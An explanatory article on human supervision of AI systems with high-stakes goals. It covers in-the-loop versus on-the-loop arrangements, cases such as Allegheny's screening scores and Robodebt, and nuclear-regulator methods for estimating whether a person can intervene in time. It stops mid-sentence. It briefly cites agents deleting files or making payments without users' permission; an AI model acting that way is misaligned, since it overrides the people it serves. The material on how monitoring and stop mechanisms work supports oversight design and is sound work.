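# Human supervision of AI systems with high-stakes goals, and when a person can intervene in time

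## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop, and which goals are high-stakes?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence as the deliberate activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening when it goes wrong. Overseers compare the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as an error rate or a professional norm, and intervene when it doesn't meet that benchmark. An intervention can be as small as correcting one output or as large as redesigning the system. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers need enough understanding to see when to act and enough control over the system for their actions to have an effect.

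Most people encounter the idea of human supervision of AI through the phrase "human in the loop", which companies, armies and lawmakers use loosely, sometimes for any arrangement with a person nearby. The phrase also has a strict meaning, which is easiest to see in an example.

### Three arrangements

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to take actions, such as running code or sending payments. Suppose a company uses one to pay its invoices. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by email, matches them against the company's orders and instructs the bank to pay. A forged invoice arrives with a real supplier's letterhead, asking for 48,000 euros to be paid into a new account. The agent accepts it as genuine.

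With a human in the loop, the agent cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. For example, an agent that pays bills prepares a transfer and shows the overseer, here a bookkeeper, a permission prompt, which is a request to approve that one payment. If she is at lunch, every bill waits in the queue until she returns, whether it is forged or real.

With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. When the agent sends the transfer, it appears on the bookkeeper's screen, and she has a button that pauses the agent and, for as long as the bank allows, calls the payment back. If she is at lunch, the transfer still goes out.

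Under full autonomy, or "human out of the loop", the agent pays without anyone watching. The company finds out that it paid the wrong party when the real supplier calls about an overdue bill.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives much the same definitions and adds advice on when to use each. Approval in advance suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. On-the-loop monitoring suits work where a human decision might come too late, or where not every step needs approval. Full autonomy may be the only choice where regular contact with an operator is impossible.

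The first two arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues ask, "Does the machine act unless halted?" in *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the loop metaphor. The distinction is old in engineering. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, lists ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the machine offers no help, and at the next few it only suggests options. At the level after those it acts once the user approves, and at the next it gives the user a limited time to veto. At higher levels the machine acts first and informs the user afterwards, at first always and then only on request or when it "decides it is necessary". At the top level it acts without any human intervention.

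People often confuse the veto rung with approval. Suppose the invoice agent announces each payment an hour ahead and then pays unless the bookkeeper objects. That hour is a holding period, a deliberate delay between a decision and its execution that gives a person time to cancel. A holding period may be a very good idea, but the payment goes through if she does nothing, so she is on the loop rather than in it.

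One agent can also work under several arrangements at once. The company might let it make payments under 500 euros unwatched, show the bookkeeper a running list of those between 500 and 10,000, and require her approval for anything above that. Whether the agent has a human in the loop then depends on the kind of action it is taking.

### Where the phrase comes from

The "loop" was originally a control loop, a circuit in which the effect of each correction returns to the sensor as the next reading. An autopilot, for example, measures the aircraft's heading, compares it with the heading the pilot has set, moves the control surfaces and measures again. A pilot who steers by hand is part of the loop. When the autopilot is on, the loop runs without the pilot, and the pilot's job changes.

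Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made supervisory control a field of study. In his definition, quoted in *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017), the operator is "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that runs the control loop itself. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people direct underwater vehicles that can do part of a search or recovery by themselves. Factories, process plants and cockpits also came to use supervisory control.

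Aviation had its own names for the two main arrangements. Human in the loop was called "management by consent", where the automation needs the pilot's agreement before it starts a new phase of the flight. The Airbus A320, for instance, does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Human on the loop was called "management by exception", where the automation flies the whole programmed route unless the pilot objects.

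The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft from May 2009, forecast that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", monitoring how the machine carried out certain decisions. The planners expected this shift because technology could, by 2047, shrink the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to millionths or billionths of a second. They also wanted people to still be able to override the system instantaneously. This is hard to reconcile with the expected speed, since no person can override a decision made in a few microseconds before it takes effect.

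Three years later, *Losing Humanity* (2012), written by Human Rights Watch with a Harvard Law School clinic, brought the terms to a wider public and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted robotic weapons into those that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, those that do so under an operator who can override them, and those that need no human input. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to make a difference, a qualification that matters well beyond weapons.

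Not all governments adopted this vocabulary. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared it with a US Defense Department directive and found that an on-the-loop weapon matches the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers weapons with and without such supervision. A weapon with an attentive operator can therefore be correctly called "on the loop" in one document and "autonomous" in the other.

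Machine learning researchers use the phrase in a different sense. In the simplest kind of human-in-the-loop machine learning, as Rahwan describes it, workers label the data that a system learns from. Anyone who marks an email as spam is doing the same thing for a mail filter. These people improve the system, but they don't stop it from doing anything, and they may never see it in use. Wilson and colleagues point out that training loops do not exist to provide oversight, so they suggest that anyone who hears the phrase should first ask whether the human takes part in training the system or in the decisions it makes once it is running.

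In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to do anything. Wilson and colleagues think the phrase is handy for marketing because it blurs being informed with being in control. They call the result "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They would drop the metaphor altogether for deployed decision systems, because a decision about a loan, for example, does not routinely flow back to where the information came from. That description fits a credit score better than an AI agent. The invoice agent reads the bank's reply to each instruction and chooses its next step accordingly, which makes it more like the autopilot. For agents, the word "loop" is a smaller problem than the failure to specify what the human can do.

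Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents combine all these histories. The user has to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons, while the developer may use the user's responses to train the next model. Their definition of human in the loop is correspondingly broad and includes giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data. By that definition, a bookkeeper who rates the agent's work every Friday is in the loop, even though she can't stop a payment on Tuesday. The strict definition is therefore more useful for questions of safety.

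### What makes a goal high-stakes

A person doesn't need to approve every decision a spam filter makes. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA's standard advises that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option. This advice doesn't specify which tasks those are.

A situation is high-stakes when one decision, or a handful, can do harm that no later correction can undo. *Low-stakes alignment*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defines a low-stakes situation as one where people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about how the system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the invoice agent only sorted bills into folders and misfiled three in a hundred, the developers could retrain it after someone complained, and the misfiled bills would have done no lasting damage.

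That test involves both the size of the harm and whether anyone can undo it. A duplicate payment of 300 euros is a nuisance, while losing the company's whole cash reserve means that wages go unpaid. Whether the harm can be undone is at least as important, and it doesn't always depend on size. Mitchell and colleagues list things that agents may do without their users' knowledge or permission, including deleting files, making financial transactions and making private data public. A bank can sometimes return money, but nobody can make medical records private again once strangers have copied them. Harm can also become harder to undo with time, as a transfer that the bank could recall in the morning may be impossible to recall by the afternoon.

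Whether a goal is high-stakes also depends on how many people it affects. Rahwan's examples include algorithms that filter the news for millions of citizens and an algorithm that controls millions of self-driving cars. One odd choice of headline has almost no effect on one reader, but the same tilt in everyone's headlines could shift a country's politics. Christiano wrote the low-stakes test to isolate a technical research problem. A news feed might well pass it because no single ranking matters much, so the number of people affected has to be considered separately.

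The last consideration is whether the goal depends on a contested value judgement. A pilot who supervises an autopilot serves a goal that everybody on board shares, which is to land safely. Rahwan contrasts this with goals where people disagree about what the system should aim for, such as how to weigh security against privacy, or how much risk a driverless car may shift from its passengers to pedestrians. An overseer can't settle such questions by watching the system more closely. Rahwan concludes that a single expert in the loop is not enough here, and that society has to agree on the trade-offs and on who bears the costs, an arrangement he calls "society in the loop". The same problem can arise with invoices. In a month when the company cannot pay everyone, the agent may have to choose between first paying a small supplier who may go bankrupt and a large one who threatens to stop deliveries.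 The bookkeeper can approve either payment, but that doesn't settle whether the choice should be hers.

A high-stakes goal is one whose pursuit can cause large or irreversible social, economic or ethical harm. Paying a company's bills on time can be a high-stakes goal, even though it sounds harmless, because an agent that pursues it has access to the company's bank account.

### What a person can supervise

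A company can put a person in charge of its agent without specifying what that person reviews. It could be the goal, the plan, individual actions or the outcome.

Supervising the goal means deciding what the agent is to achieve and within what limits. For example, an overseer might object to an instruction to pay every bill as early as possible to collect discounts, because it rewards haste over checking. The European Commission's ethics guidelines list "human-in-command" alongside human in the loop and human on the loop, and the name suits this level of supervision. The Air Force planners similarly wanted commanders to set how much autonomy a system gets for each type of mission, just as they set rules of engagement for their troops.

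The plan is how the agent will try to reach the goal. It might be this week's list of 200 payments, with their order and the accounts they will come from. A bookkeeper who reads the list before the agent pays anyone may notice that one supplier appears twice. She will probably miss the forged bill, because the list shows only a familiar name and a plausible sum. To catch it, she would have to check the individual action, which here is the transfer with its new account number.

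Supervising the outcome means checking the results afterwards, for example by comparing the month's payments with the bank statement. This can reveal patterns that no single payment shows, but it comes too late for the forged bill. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient and can protect that patient. In systemic oversight, a designer might follow the system's performance over many cases and eventually retrain it, which protects later patients.

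Supervision at one level does not replace supervision at another. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. This work starts before the machine acts and continues after it finishes. The supervisor's role can also differ between levels. The bookkeeper may be in the loop for the weekly plan, which she has to approve, but on the loop for each payment, which she only watches go out.

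Whatever level she works at, four things have to go right for an intervention to succeed. She has to notice that something is wrong with the payment. She has to judge the problem correctly, rather than assume that the supplier has changed banks. She has to act before the harm occurs, so she can't need more time than she has. And she needs a working way to stop the system, so that pressing the button keeps the money in the account.

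## Why require a person to supervise AI with high-stakes goals?

Getting all four right is hard for one bookkeeper, and the company could spend her salary on a better agent instead. The usual arguments for keeping her vary in strength and don't all support the same arrangement.

### Errors that testing missed

Developers cannot find every fault before release. A model may perform worse as conditions change from those in its training data, it may fail in a situation nobody tested, or an attacker may give it inputs designed to mislead it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which Gaube and colleagues interpret as a way to address the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place.

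Human supervision only works if people catch some of what the tests missed. Evidence from real high-stakes work is scarce, because no researcher could ethically show false risk scores to people who decide on the safety of children. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people making those decisions saw false scores because of a software fault.

The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker either "screens in" a report, which sends a social worker to the family, or screens it out. From August 2016 the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which the county's software computed from records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another the chance of a further call about the child. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the report. If the removal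 score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

It later emerged that the live database queries had been returning zeros in place of nonzero values, so a family with a long history could look like one with almost none. Tests on historical records would probably have missed this, because the fault was in the live queries. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with what the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports up to December 2017, excluding those where the law required an investigation or one was already open.

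Call workers screened in 66% of cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The gap was larger when the fault had made a child look safer. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Of the families social workers then visited in that range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. So after visiting the families that the call workers had picked out, social workers often agreed that they needed help.

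This evidence has limits. The "correct" score is itself only a prediction. More than half of the mislabelled cases were still investigated, although some may have deserved it on other grounds, since the county investigated about 45% of all reports. The workers also seem to have made up for the errors case by case without realising that the scores were faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have spotted the fault if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, but might then have trusted that summary and stopped opening the records.

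Because the study looked back at past decisions, it could not isolate what made the workers good at catching errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that the workers had heard the call, could open the records themselves, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the score existed. A worker hired later would lack that last advantage. A bookkeeper who sees only the agent's own summary, "supplier verified, amount matches", has almost none of these advantages. The Allegheny study is good evidence that people with their own sources of information can catch a machine's errors, but much weaker evidence about anyone else. Experiments on whether people notice such errors have had more mixed results.

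People also reject correct machine output. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical models beat experts at prediction, and describe "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. An overseer therefore adds some errors while removing others. In Allegheny, using both people and the score looks beneficial on balance. After the county began using the score, social workers opened a new case for 21% of the families they investigated, up from 18%, and linked another 23% to a case already open, up from 19%.

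### Facts the system does not have

A system can work as designed and still be wrong because it lacks a fact that a person could get with one phone call. Australia's government learned this at great expense from Robodebt, its 2015–2019 scheme to recover welfare overpayments.

The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission (a formal public inquiry) that investigated the scheme. For years the welfare department had compared the income recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office, and treated a discrepancy as a reason to look into a file. In about 20,000 cases a year, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Any demand for money came only after these checks.

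Under Robodebt, the recipient got a letter asking for an explanation online. Without a satisfactory answer, the system spread the employer's income figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and raised a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid. Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, loses her job and properly claims benefits from January to June. When her income is averaged over the 26 fortnights of the financial year, she appears to have earned 1,000 dollars in each, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing. The system would have sent her a bill, even though she owes nothing under the law, which bases entitlement on actual income in each fortnight.

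From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of them in the online phase. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

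Robodebt did not involve machine learning. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, stress that the calculation was simple and its harms were predictable from the start. They quote the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them during the online phase. The commission also called the system "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, because it could do nothing outside its coded rules until somebody changed them.

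The government eventually refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled 1.751 billion dollars of debts. It had hoped to save 1.7 billion over five years with the package of measures that included the scheme. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a court approved a further 475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, and puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide.

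An officer who has to apply a bad rule produces the same bad debts as an automated system, only more slowly. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the Robodebt scheme, in which officers did the work but still relied on tax-office figures when a recipient didn't respond. Officers in earlier years were useful because they could ask the employer and had to establish a debt before anyone demanded payment. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", which is a bit too simple.

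We also can't tell from Robodebt how much of the harm came from removing people, because the department changed several things at once. It accepted weaker evidence, moved the burden of proof to the recipient, made averaging routine, removed staff from the process and looked further back in time. The rule was also simple enough for a layperson to understand, so we can't infer from this case whether an overseer could spot the mistakes of a complex model.

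The Robodebt case shows that overseers depend on other people for their knowledge. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals can oversee an AI system only as well as their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected allow. The Robodebt letters cut officers off from the people affected. Putting an officer back at the screen without telephone contact with those people would not have restored that relationship.

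### Harm that the goal leaves out

Even a system with all the facts can pursue a goal that leaves out something important. The Allegheny models predicted removals and repeat calls, but the decision to investigate a family today also depends on what the caller said, whether someone investigated last month and how many social workers are free. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker may trust the score completely and still be right not to follow it. On this argument, a person needs to supervise the system to notice when it is doing damage while succeeding by its own measure.

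Robodebt's measure was the money it recovered. The benefits were meant to support people in the fortnights when they had little or no income, and averaging discards the information about which fortnights those were. Many people noticed the problem. In-house government lawyers raised the legal issue in 2014. The national council of welfare organisations wrote to the minister in December 2016, and by January 2017 the press was reporting many wrong debts. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside debts that rested on averages alone. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. Ministers defended it instead, and the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone.

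The argument supports having the goal itself supervised by someone who can change it and who doesn't depend on the savings. It is not enough for a person to notice a problem, and more approvals of individual debts would not have helped much.

### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision does harm, somebody should have to explain it, put it right and, if they were careless, bear the consequences. Software can't do any of that, so a person must be accountable for its decisions. US aviation regulations, for example, make the pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains.

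Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, raises a serious objection to this requirement. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

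One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

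Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. A journalist who covered it later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had left the pumps alone, which suggests that adding a person does not always add safety. But the operators acted on what the instruments showed them, in a control room that other people had designed. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Blaming the operators drew attention away from the control room's design and the managers' decision.

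The same thing can happen in an accounts department if the company has its bookkeeper approve 400 payments a day, shows her only the supplier's name and the sum, and reprimands her whenever a queue builds up. When the forged invoice goes through, her approval is in the log, so the company can blame her even though her review gave it no added protection.

Responsibility has to come with the means to exercise it. Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Besides understanding and control, the overseer needs time and resources, which the organisation has to supply. It is fair to hold the bookkeeper responsible for the loss of the 48,000 euros if she could see that the account number had changed, could refuse the payment on her own authority and had time to ring the supplier. If the company denied her any of these,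 the people who set up the arrangement should answer for the loss.

With this reply, the accountability argument still holds, but in a narrower form. Somebody must be answerable, but it could be the manager who decided what the agent may spend rather than a person who approves each action. In Robodebt, no officer checked each debt, but the commission could still trace decisions to particular ministers and officials, and it referred some individuals for possible prosecution. Overseers also need knowledge, authority and time, and the scholar Ben Green, in his critique of oversight mandates, doubts that legislators can count on them to have these.

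### A decision from a person

Some people would object to a machine deciding about their benefits or care, even if it made fewer mistakes than an official, because they want to explain their circumstances to someone who can be persuaded. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) takes a similar position, calling human oversight, transparency and review essential to protect older people when automated decisions affect their care.

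The dispute behind that statement is about a tool for assessing older Australians who need help at home or in residential care. A human assessor enters information about the person, and a rules-based algorithm then sets the level of funding and, for home support, the priority. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had no power to override the result. *The Medical Republic* reports in *What are human assessors good for* that Senator David Pocock asked officials what the point of the assessors was if they couldn't change anything. The question is fair, because the assessor who meets the older person doesn't decide their funding or priority.

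The Australian Government had promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services" in response to the Robodebt commission. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the aged-care tool unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the ombudsman wants a law that lets officials substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

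The department argues in its defence that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. This argument deserves more weight than critics tend to give it, since discretion can be unfair too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny, however, they found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities.

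Nobody knows how often the aged-care tool is wrong, and the ombudsman did not test this. The Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed 59% of those 224 decisions. People withdrew another 215 requests. People who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 59% is not an estimate of the overall error rate, but it is high enough to make a blanket ban on overrides hard to defend.

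It may not be reasonable to demand that a person make every decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that wherever government automates decisions, those affected should have a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of the process and published rules that outside experts can check. It did not recommend that an official make each decision. For a debt that the government can refund, a quick review by someone with the power to overturn the decision might well be enough. But a successful appeal may come too late for a frail person who goes without care in the meantime, so the case for human judgement before the decision is much stronger in such cases.

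### The cost of waiting

However, human supervision takes time, and waiting can do harm. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office, states that about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Assessors still had their override at the time. The figures don't show that human discretion caused the queue, but a second human check on every case would lengthen it unless the government also hired more staff.

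In medicine, the delay caused by waiting for human approval can matter within the hour. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and list delayed diagnosis among the risks, along with missed findings and unnecessary treatment. If a hospital required a radiologist to approve each warning before the emergency team saw it, a correct warning would wait until the radiologist was free. It would make more sense to send the warning immediately and require a doctor's decision before anyone operates.

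Robodebt's designers faced a version of this problem. They wanted to examine 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. But officers had always picked the files most likely to contain large overpayments, and the commission thought those files had probably already yielded most of the money. Many of the remaining files may not have been worth examining. There was also no need to rush and risk pursuing false debts, which can ruin a family, because late collection costs the treasury only a little interest.

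As a rough rule, requiring approval is worthwhile when the average harm prevented by a check exceeds the average cost of the check, including delay and any good actions blocked by mistake. The average harm prevented is the share of actions that are wrong, times the share of wrong actions the overseer catches, times the harm each would have done. If one payment in 2,000 is forged and the bookkeeper catches half the forgeries, checking a 48,000-euro payment saves 12 euros on average, which easily covers two minutes of her time. Checking a 30-euro payment saves less than a cent, so the company should let payments of that size through without approval.

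The calculation has two weaknesses. It relies on averages, which are a poor guide if a single bad payment would close the company, so the largest payments may deserve a check even when the expected savings are less than the cost. It also depends heavily on the share of errors that the overseer catches. If the bookkeeper has no time to look at the account number, that share is close to zero, and the company pays for the delay with almost no benefit.

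## How can one tell in advance whether a person could intervene in time?

It would be expensive for the company to wait for real errors, at 48,000 euros each, to find out how many its bookkeeper catches. Nuclear regulators face a more serious version of this problem, because they must decide before any accident whether a plant may rely on a person to prevent it. They have worked on this for decades, and much of their method is simple arithmetic.

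### A person in place of a fire barrier

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with rules for keeping such cables apart. A plant could separate them with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. If it added fire detectors and automatic suppression, it could instead use a one-hour barrier or more than six metres of space with nothing flammable in it.

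In the early 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that a widely used fire barrier material didn't last as long as the rules required. Some nuclear plants never replaced it and planned instead to send workers to operate valves and breakers by hand during a fire. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that doing this without approval broke the rules, but accepted that such actions might be adequate in some cases. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) explains how its staff can tell which actions are adequate.

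A barrier works whether or not anybody is paying attention, so a person who replaces one has to meet a high standard. A company makes a similar substitution when it removes the limit on its AI agent's payments because the bookkeeper will be watching.

### Feasible and reliable

The analysis starts by comparing the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the cue, the first sign that something is wrong, to the moment harm would occur if nobody acted. The time required consists of diagnosis time, in which the operators examine the evidence and decide that they need to act, and implementation time, in which they fetch their tools, walk to the right place, do the job and check that it worked. People easily forget the check. A bookkeeper who presses "recall" and goes back to her other work doesn't know whether the bank accepted the request.

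An action is feasible if someone has shown that a person can complete it within the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. In the NRC's example, one success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable. If the bookkeeper stops one of three forged payments in a drill, the company has learned that the intervention is possible with its set-up, but at that rate it would still lose the money two times out of three.

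Three successes out of three would be better but still weak evidence, since someone who succeeds 80% of the time will manage three in a row about half the time. Experts who advised the NRC gave an example of their target: 95% confidence that an action fails no more than once in a hundred attempts. To show that by repetition alone, a plant would need about 300 successes in a row. No plant can run that many fire drills for each valve, so the NRC looks at how much time is left over instead.

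Besides considering time, the NRC's 2012 guidance on fire risk has analysts check whether there are enough cues for a diagnosis, whether there are enough operators, whether they can reach the place where they need to act, and whether the equipment will still work. If the answer to any of these is no, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1, so the plant may not count on the action. This is harsh, but it prevents the common mistake of giving a plan partial credit because a capable person is somewhere in the building.

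### Why one successful test is not enough

Even if a crew completes the action in a drill with a few minutes to spare, the NRC still wants extra time, partly because a drill is easier than a fire. Drills don't include smoke-filled corridors or flooded floors. In a real fire, a door may be locked, a valve wheel may be stiff, and the person the crew needs may be busy at the other end of the plant. Fires also differ, and a fast one leaves less time than the one in the drill. People differ too, in strength, memory and how they react to smoke or to wearing a breathing mask.

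The NRC looked for data on how much time these things add but found none it could use. So in April and May 2004 it asked six experts in fields such as plant operation, fire risk and human factors to go through imagined fires step by step and estimate how much longer each step would take than in a drill. In one case, a fire threatened a cooling-water system, and two workers had to pull breakers and close a valve in different rooms. This was supposed to take 24 minutes in the drill, and on average the experts expected it to take about 50% longer in a real fire. They disagreed a good deal, and one thought a valve that took 4 minutes to close in the drill might take 14.

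In a harder case, three valves had already closed by themselves before the workers arrived. The drill time was 32 minutes, and the experts added between 11 and 28 minutes. They finally agreed that the time available should be at least twice the drill time.

This factor of two is the judgement of six people, not a measurement. The NRC says the factor is not a fixed rule, and it dropped the regulation for which it had convened the panel. According to the report, operators can also overestimate their speed, and a panel that must reach consensus may lose its minority views. Still, doubling the drill time is a sensible starting point for anyone without a better method, provided that the drill was fair. The NRC wants plants to choose the crew at random, not from those who have just finished training, and to leave the tools where they normally are. If a company tests its stop button with the engineer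 who built it, and she knows the test is coming, the result is a best-case response time.

### The time margin

The NRC's 2012 guidance turns the comparison into a number:

time margin = (time from fault to harm − delay until the cue − time required) ÷ time required

Suppose the bank lets the company recall a transfer for 30 minutes. The transfer appears on the bookkeeper's screen after 10 minutes, and she needs 8 minutes to notice it, ring the supplier and recall the money. The margin is (30 − 10 − 8) ÷ 8, which is 1.5, or 150%. At a margin of zero she would finish just as the 30 minutes ran out, and below zero the intervention isn't feasible. The experts' factor of two corresponds to a margin of 100%.

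A late cue reduces the time a person has to intervene, just as a fast fault does. If the transfer appears on the screen only after 20 minutes, the margin drops to 25%. The same would happen if the screen were as quick as before but the bank cut the recall period to 20 minutes. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since the company can probably speed up its own screen more easily than it can change the bank's terms.

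Margins from different sources may not be comparable, because analysts don't always end the delay at the same point. In the 2007 report the delay ends when the cue appears, while in the 2012 guidance it ends when the operators acknowledge the cue. If the bookkeeper spends 2 of her 8 minutes noticing the transfer, the later convention gives a margin of (30 − 12 − 6) ÷ 6, or 200%, although her situation is the same. It seems safer to include noticing in the time required, because a slow reaction to an alert then counts as a weakness of the person's task and not as a property of the fault.

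### From a margin to a probability

The margin uses a single number for the time required, but a task that takes one person 40 seconds may take someone else two minutes. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, a 2024 conference paper, warns that single-number estimates can hide the risk that comes from differences in crews and plant conditions.

Most crews usually finish at around the same time, while a few take far longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, describes this well. Researchers at a US national laboratory compared several distributions with recorded completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best. The NRC later recommended it for modelling the time required in its 2022 method for estimating human error.

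Shalabi, in *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, gives the usual formula for the chance that a crew fails to respond in time. Turned round, it gives the chance of success:

chance of acting in time = Φ(ln(time available ÷ median time required) ÷ σ)

The median is the time within which half of all people finish, and σ, the log standard deviation, measures how much people's times vary. Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. Shalabi first subtracts the time needed to carry out the action and applies the formula only to the thinking time. Here the formula covers the whole response.

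Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the median is 60 seconds and σ is 0.5, so about two thirds of people take between 36 and 99 seconds. With 120 seconds available, the ratio is 2. Its natural logarithm is 0.69, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 1.39. About 92% of a bell curve lies below that value. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation with a σ of 0.28, the value used in the NRC's 2022 method and based on data on control-room crews.

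| Time available | Margin over the median | Acts in time, σ = 0.5 | Acts in time, σ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | −50% | 8% | 1% |
| 60 seconds | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 92% | 99.3% |
| 240 seconds | 300% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

A window exactly as long as the typical person needs is therefore too short half the time. But someone who sees a 60-second window and an average response time of 60 seconds in a safety document might well think that the system passes.

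The spread matters nearly as much as the median. Control-room crews, who share training and procedures, would need a little under two minutes to succeed 99% of the time, while the more varied group would need more than three. The NRC warns that a spread of 0.28 may be too low even for reactor staff who work outside the control room. People who supervise AI agents usually have less training in common than reactor crews do, so I expect their spread to be larger, but this needs measuring.

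A delayed alert also has a large effect here. If a fault does its damage after 240 seconds, 99.7% of the more varied group act in time when the alert is immediate, 92% when it comes after 120 seconds, and half when it comes after 180 seconds.

The time available can vary as well, and using its average overstates the chance of success. If half of all faults leave 60 seconds and the other half 180, the average is 120 seconds, for which the table gives a 92% chance. But people with a σ of 0.5 would succeed in 50% of the 60-second cases and about 99% of the 180-second ones, or roughly 74% overall. In its method, the NRC allows analysts to use a single value for the time available when they have no range, but notes that this underestimates the chance of failure.

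### Four conditions in a row

Acting in time is only one of four conditions for a successful intervention. The person must also notice the problem, judge it correctly and have a stop that works. If each condition holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones held, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the intervention fails about one time in three. For it to succeed 90% of the time, each condition would have to hold in about 97.4% of such cases.

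The NRC's 2022 method has the same structure. It treats detecting a cue, understanding the situation, deciding and acting as separate steps, and estimates how often each fails given that the earlier ones succeeded. It then combines the chance of such an error with the chance that time runs out:

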